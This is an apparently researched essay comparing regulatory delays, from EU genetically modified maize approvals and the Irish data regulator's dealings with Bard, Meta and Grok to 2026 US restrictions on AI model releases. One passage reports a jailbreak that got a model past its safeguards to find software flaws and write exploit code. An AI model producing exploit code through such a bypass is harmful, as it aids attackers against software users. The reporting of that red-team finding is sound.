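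The EU had also argued that individual applications took so long because the science was uncertain and regulators needed more information. The panel accepted part of this argument. It read "undue delay" as an unjustifiable loss of time, so a long review could be lawful if the regulator had a good reason for each part of it, including a real need for data. But it held that uncertain or changing science did not entitle a regulator to put off its decision indefinitely. A regulator in doubt could refuse the product, approve it with conditions or, if the evidence was insufficient for a proper risk assessment, restrict it provisionally. The panel reasoned that the duty to avoid undue delay would mean nothing if caution could justify endless postponement. The EU also could not keep applicants waiting because it wanted better legislation first.

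This helps distinguish a reasonable information request from stalling, but the ruling was narrow. The panel treated the freeze as a procedural decision to delay, so it did not have to decide whether any of the crops were safe.

The remedy was weak as well. According to the Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, which covers the panel's interim report, the panel recommended nothing about the general freeze because the EU had since approved a product. The EU had until January 2008 to comply with the other recommendations. The United States then asked for permission to retaliate, but a month later both sides suspended the arbitration, and the US trade representative still lists the dispute as pending. Only governments can bring such cases, and the cases are slow. The panel postponed the target date for its own final report five times.

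An EU spokesman said in 2006 that things had changed completely because the EU had decided on ten GM products since the complaint. But the Commission did not approve a new GM crop for growing in Europe until 2010.

### Seven years to a first vote

Spain handled Pioneer's application for maize 1507 and assessed it favourably in August 2003. Other member states objected, and their talks with the Commission ended without agreement on 13 May 2004. *Judgment of the General Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2013) describes what the Commission did next.

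| Commission asked EFSA | EFSA answered | What EFSA concluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2004 | January 2005 | No evidence of likely harm |
| July 2006 | November 2006 | Confirmed its first opinion |
| July 2008 | October 2008 | Confirmed its earlier opinions |
| June 2010 | October 2011 | Updated the risk assessment and its advice on managing risks, including to butterflies and moths |
| June and September 2012 | October 2012 | Two further updates |

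The member states first voted on 25 February 2009, 1,749 days after the talks ended. EFSA spent 458 of those days working on an opinion. The other 1,291 days exceeded the limit of 120, and the judgment mentions no request to Pioneer for more data in that time. The Commission argued that the 120 days began only with the second opinion, in November 2006, but even then they would have run out in March 2007.

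Pioneer sued in May 2007. In January 2009, the Commission called the vote Pioneer had been asking for, and the court closed the case without a ruling. The vote was deadlocked, and the Commission then had to send its draft to the Council "without delay". Ten months later it had not done so, and in April 2010 Pioneer sued again.

The Commission first replied that sending a draft was only a preparatory step, which nobody could sue over. The judges answered that this would let the Commission block a final decision indefinitely and leave the applicant with no case to bring. The Commission also said it had needed time to examine its options, but did not tell the court what they were. It argued that a decision on one crop might prejudge a wider political debate about GM farming. The judges pointed out that the Commission had approved a GM potato, BASF's Amflora, in March 2010.

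The Commission's best argument was new science. In 2010 an outside institute raised concerns about the maize, and EFSA updated its advice the next year. On 18 June 2012, two days before the court hearing, the Commission asked Pioneer to change its monitoring plan and propose ways to protect butterflies and moths. Pioneer refused, saying its application already covered these points. Agreeing would also have lost Pioneer its place in the procedure, since the Commission told the court that such changes would produce a different draft, which would have to go back to the committee.

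In September 2013 the court ruled for Pioneer. The Commission had been in breach since March 2010, before it raised any of the new concerns, and the directive did not allow it to delay the procedure over an applicant's refusal to amend its file. Research on GM crops will always produce something new, and the judges wrote that the Commission could not "in a dilatory manner, repeatedly request opinions from EFSA" while it waited. They did not rule out repeat requests altogether, and in an earlier case the EU's highest court had let the Commission seek a new opinion on a sensitive and complex matter.

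### After the ruling

The Commission sent its proposal to the Council in November 2013. The following February, 19 member states opposed it, but they had only 210 of the 260 votes needed to reject it. Under the old procedure the Commission then had to adopt its own proposal, and Agence Europe's *Despite overwhelming political opposition of Council, TC 1507 will be cultivated* (2014) treated that outcome as certain.

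The Commission started the approval procedure for maize 1507 again. The European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament resolution of 6 October 2016* cites new scientific information and a judgment of December 2013 as the reasons. In that case, brought by Hungary, the General Court annulled the approval of the Amflora potato because the Commission had obtained and relied on a new EFSA opinion without sending its amended drafts back to the committees. The Commission had reason to fear making the same mistake with maize 1507, but that hardly explains why it took until July 2016 to present a new draft.

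The new draft was more careful than the old one, requiring farmers to plant areas of other maize, partly to slow the spread of resistant pests, and to keep the crop 20 metres from protected habitats. By then EFSA had updated its first opinion six times without changing its basic conclusion. The member states deadlocked in January 2017 and again in March. DW's *EU nations vote against GM crops* (2017) reports that most countries voted against the maize, but again too few for a qualified majority. The decision went back to the Commission, which has not made it.

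Meunier (2024) argues in *Through its silence, the European Commission has been keeping Mon810 maize authorised* that no law sets a date for this last step. The article, from a French group that monitors GM crops, also describes a case where the same silence has helped the company. Monsanto's maize MON810, the only GM crop that farmers grow commercially in the EU, was approved for ten years in 1998. Monsanto applied in time to renew the approval, EFSA gave a favourable opinion in 2009, and the member states deadlocked in the same two months of 2017. But under the rules for renewals, an old approval continues until the Commission decides, so farmers may still plant MON810 wherever their country has not banned it. The Commission said in October 2024 that it was reflecting "on the way forward".

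The Commission can decide quickly when it wants to. It has approved GM crops for import as food or animal feed less than six months after EFSA's opinion. The European Commission (2025) said of one set of import approvals that it was legally obliged to decide after the member states had deadlocked. Maize 1507 was approved for import and could be eaten in the EU while the application to grow it was still pending. Growing the maize poses a risk to butterflies from its pollen that importing the grain does not, but EFSA had assessed cultivation as well. The more obvious difference is political, since many governments oppose growing GM crops in their own countries, while European livestock farmers depend on imported feed.

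### Companies that gave up

BASF, the German chemical company, spent 13 years getting its Amflora potato approved. DW's *Giving in?* (2012) reports that less than two years after the approval, BASF stopped selling the potato in Europe and moved the headquarters of its plant science business to North Carolina. A year later, it dropped its applications for three other potatoes, citing "uncertainty in the regulatory environment and threats of field destructions" (BASF, 2013). The court annulled Amflora's approval in December 2013, after BASF had stopped selling the potato.

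Monsanto announced in July 2013 that it would withdraw applications to grow five kinds of maize, a soybean and a sugar beet. CHEManager (2013) linked the decision to the industry's frustration with years of delay. Monsanto kept its application to renew MON810, the one case where delay benefited the company. Pioneer later withdrew two applications for maize that combined 1507 with other modifications, according to the campaign site GMWatch.

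Many drug companies withdraw from an EMA review to avoid a negative scientific opinion. These companies left for other reasons, and delay was only one of them. BASF had to keep its German test sites under constant guard, and a board member said that most European consumers, farmers and politicians did not accept the technology. An approved seed is worth little if farmers won't plant it or their government bans it. Since 2015 member states have been able to opt out of growing a GM crop that the EU has approved, and 18 of today's 27 have done so for MON810 in all or part of their territory. A crop approved quickly in 2005 might still have failed commercially, although Pioneer evidently valued the market enough to sue twice.

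The EU has since exempted some newer plants from this procedure instead of fixing it. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) announced rules that divide plants made with newer techniques, such as gene editing, into two categories and leave one under the existing GM law. Maize 1507 carries a gene from a bacterium and belongs in neither category, so the existing law still applies to it.

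### What a court can do about delay

An applicant must call on an EU institution to act before suing it for failure to act. If two months pass without a proper response, the applicant has two more months to sue. The court then asks whether the institution had a duty to act when it received the demand. A successful applicant gets a declaration and its legal costs, and the institution must take the steps needed to comply.

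Pioneer's second case lasted almost three and a half years, and the ruling covered only the Commission's missing proposal to the Council. Meunier (2013), in *UE*, noted that the court had set no deadline or penalty and that the Commission could still propose a refusal. The first lawsuit had led to a committee vote and the second to a Council vote, so Pioneer spent more than six years in litigation to move its application two steps. A remedy this slow is useless for a product with a short commercial life, such as an AI model.

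Pioneer was the only company to have sued the Commission in this way by 2013. Meunier suggested that others held back because a Commission under pressure might propose a refusal without taking time to discuss EFSA's concerns with them. An applicant can also complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration but cannot issue binding orders. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Does EU's delay in approving GMO imports constitute 'maladministration?'* (2016) reports that the Ombudsman found maladministration in the Commission's repeated failure to meet its deadlines for GM imports between 2012 and 2014.

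American law has a broader rule. The Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to finish their business within a reasonable time, and courts may compel action that an agency has "unreasonably delayed". Courts judge delay by six factors from a 1984 D.C. Circuit case, Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. Federal Communications Commission. The time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason", and a deadline set by Congress may supply the standard. Courts tolerate delay less when people's health is at stake than when only money is. They also consider what other work the agency would have to put off and how much harm the delay does. They can find a delay unreasonable without any sign of bad faith.

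A court can reject even a strong claim of delay because of an agency's other work. In 1991 Barr Laboratories, a generic drug maker, complained to the same court that the FDA was missing its legal deadline of 180 days. The judges agreed that the FDA was breaking the law but refused to order it to speed up, because moving Barr to the front of the queue would only delay the other applicants. A court could turn down a chemical company stuck in the EPA's backlog for the same reason.

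If the court does step in, it normally orders the agency to decide but leaves the decision to the agency. In 2007 two environmental groups asked the EPA to ban the insecticide chlorpyrifos. In 2015, after the groups had gone to court over the delay for a second time, a federal appeals court ordered the EPA to answer. The EPA rejected their request in March 2017.

Both systems help applicants least when the regulator has stopped the clock to wait for their answers, because it can then blame them for the delay. Pioneer's case was unusually strong because the Commission didn't ask the company for anything until two years after it sued.

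### The closest case to a pure de facto refusal

Pioneer could not have ended the delay by answering questions. The Commission put nearly all of them to EFSA, which answered every time, and no data would satisfy a government that opposes GM crops on principle. Pioneer could have met only one request, made in 2012, about monitoring and butterflies. By then the Commission was already in breach, and a helpful answer would have sent the draft back to the committee.

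Between 2005 and 2008 the Commission twice asked EFSA to reconsider a question it had already answered, and EFSA gave the same answer both times. The concerns raised in 2010 and 2011 were more substantial and led to better conditions in the 2016 draft. But the Commission still has not decided, even though it has had a draft that takes account of those concerns since the 2017 votes.

The Commission was responsible for most of the delay up to 2009 and for all of it since March 2017. The member states share the blame. In repeated votes, too few of them backed either approval or refusal, which let each government avoid responsibility for the result.

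In most of the earlier cases, the regulator was missing information it could legitimately ask for, such as pregnancy data on thalidomide or Oklo's accident analysis. Maize 1507, by contrast, has had a favourable scientific opinion since 2005. If the Commission refused it, it would have to explain why it was departing from its own advisers' opinion, and Pioneer could challenge that explanation in court. Approving it would mean overriding most of the member states. The Commission can avoid both by waiting, and the delay does it little harm.

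The delay gave the Commission very little leverage over Pioneer. When the Commission asked for changes, Pioneer had been waiting eleven years and had no reason to expect that agreeing would bring a decision sooner.

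## Ireland's Data Protection Commission and the launches of Bard and Meta AI

Unlike a genetically modified crop, a new chatbot needs no general approval under EU data protection law before launch. But in 2023 Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard for about a month because the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) had questions. In 2024 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, delayed training its AI models on Europeans' posts by eleven months at the DPC's request.

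### What the DPC can threaten

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that operates in several member states deals mainly with the regulator in the country where it has its main EU office. Google, Meta, X and many other American technology firms chose Ireland, so the Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead regulator for their products across the EU.

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, such as people's consent or a "legitimate interest" of the company that their rights do not outweigh. If the planned use is likely to put people at high risk, the company must first write an impact assessment describing the risks and how it will reduce them. It must consult the regulator beforehand only if a high risk remains despite those measures. The regulator then has eight weeks to respond, which it can extend by six weeks, and it can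 stop the clock while it waits for information. It responds with written advice rather than a licence.

Most contact before a launch is voluntary. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) calls its supervision of AI a "quasi-regulatory sandbox", separate from its formal inquiries, through which it tries to influence a product's design before the company starts using people's data. A company that takes part knows that the same agency can demand information, order it to stop using the data, and fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. (The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission separate powers over AI models.)

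The DPC's fines are large but can take years to impose and collect. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that the DPC has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and that companies have paid barely €20 million, less than half of one percent, because a court must confirm a fine before it falls due. In September 2026 the DPC fined Google more than €400 million in a case related to complaints from as far back as 2018, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). Court rulings can also affect the DPC's orders. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026) describes the DPC reconsidering one such order a year after it fined TikTok €530 million.

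A company planning to launch next week can largely ignore a fine it may have to pay in several years, but an order to withdraw a running product is harder to ignore. Google had just seen a competitor receive such an order when Italy's data protection regulator temporarily banned ChatGPT in spring 2023. According to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, the service returned on 28 April after OpenAI dealt with the regulator's immediate complaints.

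### Bard's missing month

Google announced Bard in February 2023, opened it to users in the United States and Britain in March, and by May offered it in more than 180 countries and territories, but not in the EU. In May it told the DPC that it intended to launch in the EU in June. The DPC replied with "a detailed set of questions", its deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, told The Irish Times (2023).

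On 13 June Politico reported that the launch, which Google had planned for that week, would not go ahead. In a statement quoted by Silicon Republic, an Irish technology news site, Doyle said the DPC had had no detailed briefing "nor sight of a data protection impact assessment or any supporting documentation". He added that Bard "will not now launch this week". The DPC had issued no order, though Doyle's wording resembles a ruling. Doyle himself later said that Google had paused the launch.

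Google launched Bard in the EU on 13 July, 27 to 31 days late, depending on which weekday it had originally chosen. It had added a "privacy hub" and clearer notices about how it used and stored people's data. Users could keep their conversations out of model training and the reviews Google carried out to improve Bard. Google also promised the DPC a report after three months. These changes were useful but modest, and all concerned notices and settings rather than the model. Meyer (2023) pointed out in *Google brings Bard A.I. to Europe and Brazil* that OpenAI already gave people in the EU a similar way to opt out.

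Google was responsible for most of the lost month. It gave the DPC six weeks' notice at best, and it had not sent the document that a data protection regulator would ask for first. Krawczyk and Subramanya (2023) wrote in the launch post, *Bard's latest update*, that Google had "proactively engaged" with privacy regulators, which is hard to reconcile with the DPC's complaint in the week of the planned launch. The DPC's request was also easy to meet if Google had already written an impact assessment, and if it hadn't, the DPC had a good reason to ask. EU users got Bard almost four months after British ones, but the DPC's questions account for only one of those months. Google chose to wait for the other three, perhaps because it expected such questions.

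Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, was asking Google similar questions at the time, under a law almost identical to the EU's. In a letter dated 15 June, the ICO (2023) requested any impact assessments for Bard and for PaLM 2, the language model behind it, and information on eight other points. But Bard had already been available in Britain for nearly three months, so Google could answer while people went on using it. The DPC had some leverage that the ICO lacked, because it asked before Bard launched in the EU.

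### Meta's eleven months

Meta's plans raised the harder question of whether a company may train a model on people's posts without their consent. In March 2024 Meta told the DPC that it wanted to use public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in the EU. It planned to rely on legitimate interest and let people opt out. From 22 May it sent more than two billion notifications and emails with a link to an objection form. A new privacy policy was due to take effect on 26 June, and ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data* took this to mean that training would start soon after.

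In early June noyb, an Austrian campaign group founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, complained to regulators in eleven countries. Wolters Kluwer's *Meta’s AI Arriving in Europe* reports that noyb asked for an immediate stop and for the GDPR's urgency procedure, which lets a national regulator take temporary measures in its own country without waiting for the lead authority. If the DPC had done nothing, another regulator might have acted.

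Meta paused on 14 June. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) welcomed "the decision by Meta" in *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024). On the same day, Meta's privacy policy director, Fratta (2024), wrote in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* that the company was disappointed by the DPC's "request". Meta had no order to appeal, because nobody had issued one. Both descriptions of the pause can be accurate, as they could when the EPA got chemical companies to suspend their own reviews.

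| Period | Days | Who had to act next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 June to 4 September 2024 | 82 | DPC: talks with Meta and other regulators |
| 4 September to 19 December 2024 | 106 | European Data Protection Board: opinion |
| 19 December 2024 to 27 May 2025 | 159 | Meta: new plan and notice to users; DPC: review |

Regulators used more than half of this time to settle questions among themselves. The DPC took twelve weeks to ask for an opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators. It asked, for the whole industry, at what stages an AI model involves personal data and how to judge the legal basis a company claims. Meta could not have shortened the wait by answering faster, and neither could Pioneer in its own case. But the Board gave its opinion within four months, and the DPC, unlike the European Commission in Pioneer's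 case, then acted on the answer.

In its opinion, the Board gave regulators general criteria and accepted that legitimate interest could sometimes justify training. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) claims that the opinion "affirmed that our original approach met our legal obligations". That overstates the opinion, since the Board had not ruled on any particular company, and Meta changed its plan afterwards.

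The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists the changes Meta made. Meta made the objection form easier to use, put it inside its apps and gave people longer notice. It updated its legal and risk assessments. It also took steps to remove identifying details and to filter both the training data and the models' output. The DPC required a report in October 2025 on how well these measures worked.

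Some of these concessions are smaller than they look. Meta had already sent notices and offered a form in 2024. The DPC also counts people's access to the form for over a year as an improvement, but that was mostly a result of the delay. The filters may matter more, though the DPC does not explain in its statement how far they went beyond Meta's original plan. The new plan was wider than the old one in one respect, because it included people's conversations with Meta's AI assistant, which in 2024 Meta had mentioned only as something it might use later.

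Meta began training within days of the DPC's statement, according to Goodwin's *Meta AI training Will Be Challenged at Europe’s Highest Court* (2025), a law firm's summary of a Computer Weekly article. The delay was 335 days, counted from 26 June 2024, when the new privacy policy would have taken effect, to 27 May 2025.

### Was the DPC too strict or too soft?

Fratta called the pause "a step backwards for European innovation". He argued that without local data Meta could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience", so it would not launch its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe for now.

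Europeans did wait longer for the assistant, but Meta chose to tie its launch to training on their posts. That training had still not begun when Meta AI reached 41 European countries in March 2025. Maginative's *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities* quotes a Meta manager confirming that the model behind it had not been trained on EU users' data. So Meta could presumably have launched something similar in 2024. Fratta may still have been right about quality, since the first European version offered only a chat function in six languages.

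In the summer of 2024 Meta also announced that it would keep its next models out of the EU. The Decoder, a German AI news site, interpreted this as an attempt to press the EU to change its rules, and saw the same motive in Apple's decision to hold back some of its AI features. A company with hundreds of millions of European users can at least try to make them blame the regulator for the wait. Oklo could hardly have put that kind of pressure on the NRC, because nobody was using its reactor yet.

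Fratta's stronger point was about fairness. He wrote that Google and OpenAI had already trained models on Europeans' data, and that Meta was being more open about it. The Decoder accepted the fact but replied that neither users nor regulators had explicitly approved what Google and OpenAI did. Even so, a regulator that relies on companies to notify it voluntarily will tend to delay the ones that do.

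Campaigners had the opposite complaint. In May 2025, shortly before the DPC published its statement, noyb wrote that some data protection authorities had become little more than "a messenger for Meta", because they told people to opt out instead of telling Meta to stop. Noyb wanted Meta to ask for consent and argued that if 10% of users agreed, Meta would have enough text to learn Europe's languages. Noyb offered no test of that figure. It also warned that damages of €500 for each of about 400 million users would total €200 billion.

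The DPC let the training go ahead without consent, even though the lack of consent was noyb's main objection. But its public statements mention only "a number of issues" with the original plan, so it may never have asked Meta to obtain consent. Insisting on consent would also have been difficult once the Board had accepted that legitimate interest could be enough. The DPC never formally approved the training, but Meta didn't need approval and could proceed after the DPC listed the improvements and promised to keep monitoring.

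Others still treated the Irish authority's position as an approval. On 23 May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to grant a consumer group an injunction against Meta, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) described the ruling as following "a positive decision" by the Irish authority. Hamburg's data protection commissioner remained critical. In July the commissioner leading the challenge to Meta predicted that it would reach the EU's highest court.

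### X starts without asking

On 7 May 2024, while Meta was still preparing its notices, X, formerly Twitter, began using its European users' public posts to train its chatbot Grok. X offered users some protections only months later, and did not give them to everyone at once. The DPC said it had asked X to stop, or to defer the next version of Grok, and that X had refused both requests. X denied breaking the law.

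In August the DPC went to the Irish High Court under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act, which lets it seek an urgent order suspending, restricting or prohibiting a company's use of personal data. According to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024), no lead regulator in the EU had taken such action before. X called the orders the DPC wanted "draconian", according to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024). But on 8 August, after the judge had agreed that the matter was urgent, X agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. On 4 September X made that promise permanent and said it had already deleted the data, and the court made no order.

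The DPC therefore got a result in under a month. But X had already held the data for about twelve weeks, and the judge understood from a letter in the case that X was using the posts to train the first version of Grok. X promised to delete the posts and not to use them again, but the published terms did not require it to withdraw or retrain a model already trained on them. The DPC also did not get the delay it wanted, because X's sister company xAI released Grok-2 on 13 August, five days after the hearing.

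X lost less time than Meta. Meta gave the DPC three months' warning and was delayed by eleven months. X gave no warning that delayed its start, and it lost the use of one batch of posts. X also had to defend itself in court, where a judge might have ordered much more if the case against it had been stronger. Still, a company comparing the two cases in September 2024 would have seen little benefit in asking the DPC first.

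### Concessions and lost time

| | Time lost in the EU | What the DPC obtained | What the company kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bard | About a month | Clearer notices, opt-outs, a later report | The model |
| Meta's training | About eleven months | Better notices and objection form, filters, new assessments, a later report | Training without consent |
| Grok | No known delay to a release | Deletion of twelve weeks of posts | The models |

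The DPC obtained only somewhat more from Meta after eleven months of delay than it had from Google after one. The extra time was mostly due to unsettled law. If the Board's opinion had existed in June 2024, the DPC could have started then on the work that took it and Meta five months in 2025, part of which was spent giving users notice. Later companies can use the same opinion without waiting for it.

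The pause also delayed less of Meta's work than its length suggests. Meta lost the use of one source of data in one region, but it kept developing models on other data and released several versions of Llama during the pause, including Llama 4 in April 2025. Google faced a more direct threat, because Bard was unavailable in the EU while the questions remained open, but the company could easily wait a month.

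Neither case was a de facto refusal. Google could answer what the DPC asked, and did. Meta had to wait for regulators to agree on the law, but the talks ended with a start date. Bard, which Google renamed Gemini in February 2024, is still available in the EU, as is Meta AI.

The DPC had a stronger reason to step in before training than before an ordinary product launch, because a company can change a privacy setting at any time but cannot easily remove a person's posts from a trained model. Meta also published its models for anyone to download, which made removal even harder, as noyb pointed out, because Meta could hardly recall the copies.

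### From questions to inquiries

On 12 September 2024 the Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2024) opened a formal inquiry into whether Google should have carried out an impact assessment before it used Europeans' data to develop PaLM 2. The DPC had wanted to know much the same about Bard fifteen months earlier. By the time the inquiry opened, Google had moved its chatbot to a newer family of models, so the inquiry could still lead to a fine but could no longer delay anything commercially important.

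X's promise had covered only one batch of posts, and in April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok. In November 2026 the DPC objected to X training models on information that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about people other than the agent's users. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, citing Politico, reports that X suspended this use after the DPC asked it to. In 2024 a request had not been enough, and the DPC had to go to court. X may have complied this time because of that case, or because it needed these data less. As in 2024, the DPC stepped in only after X had begun training on the data.

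## The US government and the releases of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

When X refused the Irish regulator's request, the regulator had to go to court. In June 2026 the US government sent a letter that got two of Anthropic's models taken offline within hours. Less than two weeks later it asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, to temporarily withhold its new GPT-5.6 models from the general public, and OpenAI agreed. No federal law requires a company to get approval before releasing an AI model, and President Trump had just signed an order that made government reviews of new models voluntary.

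### Executive order 14409

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Its third section gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities", such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which test results make a model a "covered frontier model".

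The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners, who may get the model before the public does. Tom's Hardware reports that a draft in May had allowed 90 days.

The order gives the government no power to block a release. Officials do not have to reach a conclusion by day 30, and a developer can decline to take part without breaking any rule. By default, the company may go ahead, as a chemical company could before 2016, but the order contains nothing like the EPA's power to seek a ban.

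Under section 3(c), nothing in the part of the order about frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This protects companies less than it seems to, because another clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

The agencies had until 1 August to finish their work, so both companies launched their models before the test or the framework existed.

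| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2 June | Trump signs the order |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce restricts both models, and Anthropic shuts them off for everyone |
| 24 June | OpenAI's chief executive tells staff that the government wants a staggered release |
| 26 June | OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies; Commerce lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
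| 30 June | Commerce lifts its controls on both Anthropic models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 3 August | The White House announces that the framework is complete |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Opus 5.5, and OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna |

### Anthropic's 19 days

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers detect and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners who would use it to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

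The letter from Commerce arrived at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The company had less than ninety minutes to comply, Gizmodo reports. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone worldwide. The letter also reversed the default outcome for Anthropic alone, since it now needed the government's permission and its competitors did not.

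#### The reasons

The letter did not specify the danger. Anthropic was told orally that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published after the dispute, traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

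Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. The company concluded that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic was judging its own product, but *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

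The government may have had a better argument than the one it made. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, so an official could reasonably fear that a small gap in the safeguards would lead to a larger one. But that fear applies to any model this strong, because nobody knows how to make safeguards that always hold. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Just Security noted that the government had published neither its order nor its reasons, so outsiders had little to weigh against Anthropic's argument.

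#### The legal basis

Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. They appeal to the department because it can impose the requirement immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to apply export law to the mere use of a model.

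Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why Commerce's legal case was doubtful. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but its restrictions applied to foreign nationals from every country and named no military use. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Even if that law covered the models, Commerce still had to show that using a model counts as exporting it.

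Giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology to that person. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and had decided in 2016 that the mere possibility of access is not a release. Its best counterargument would be that competitors can use "distillation", which means asking a model huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has often accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the rules for software don't treat a program as released just because an expert could, with great effort, reconstruct its source code.

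Some lawyers were more sympathetic to the government. Before the letter became public, Lawfare wrote that there was at least a "facially plausible legal framework". A company other than Anthropic sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before any court had decided whether they were legal. Anthropic objected publicly but complied and negotiated, which was probably the quicker way to get its product back even if it would have won in court.

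Members of Congress also asked questions. An 18 June letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) called the action a "significant new application" of export powers. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and had not needed to.

#### What Anthropic agreed to

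Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says testers at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If Anthropic's tests of the weaker models were right, its customers lost some useful help, and attackers could still use another model to get whatever the classifier blocked.

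Anthropic's promises about future models were probably more valuable to the government. The company will give officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It will also assign staff to work beside the government's testers, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide computing power for government research. Some of these commitments extended work the company had done with the government for nearly two years.

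Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls in a letter of 30 June. According to Spencer Fane, the letter mentions three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter gives no criteria for doing so and offers Anthropic no hearing or appeal. Anthropic will therefore have a strong reason to answer officials' future questions about its models, even if no law requires it to.

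### GPT-5.6 and its twenty customers

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company thought it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect the government to limit it to about 20 customers and approve each one.

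The request came from two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026) reports that Altman told his staff on 24 June that officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". Two days later, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* used softer wording, referring to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

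After that, the process looked more like the reviews of drugs and reactors. CAISI tested the models, and OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions. Reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. Quartz (2026) reports that the reviewers were interested in the flagship model's abilities in biology as well as hacking, although the classified test in Trump's order covers only cyber capabilities. With its experts on hand, OpenAI could presumably answer questions in a day or two that might have stopped the clock on a drug review for three months.

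Altman said afterwards that OpenAI had made "many changes" during these talks, but he did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). They could have been important new safeguards or small adjustments. The government has not published its questions either, so two of the tests used for the earlier cases cannot be applied directly: whether the company could answer the questions and whether the list got shorter. The quick release suggests that OpenAI could answer them.

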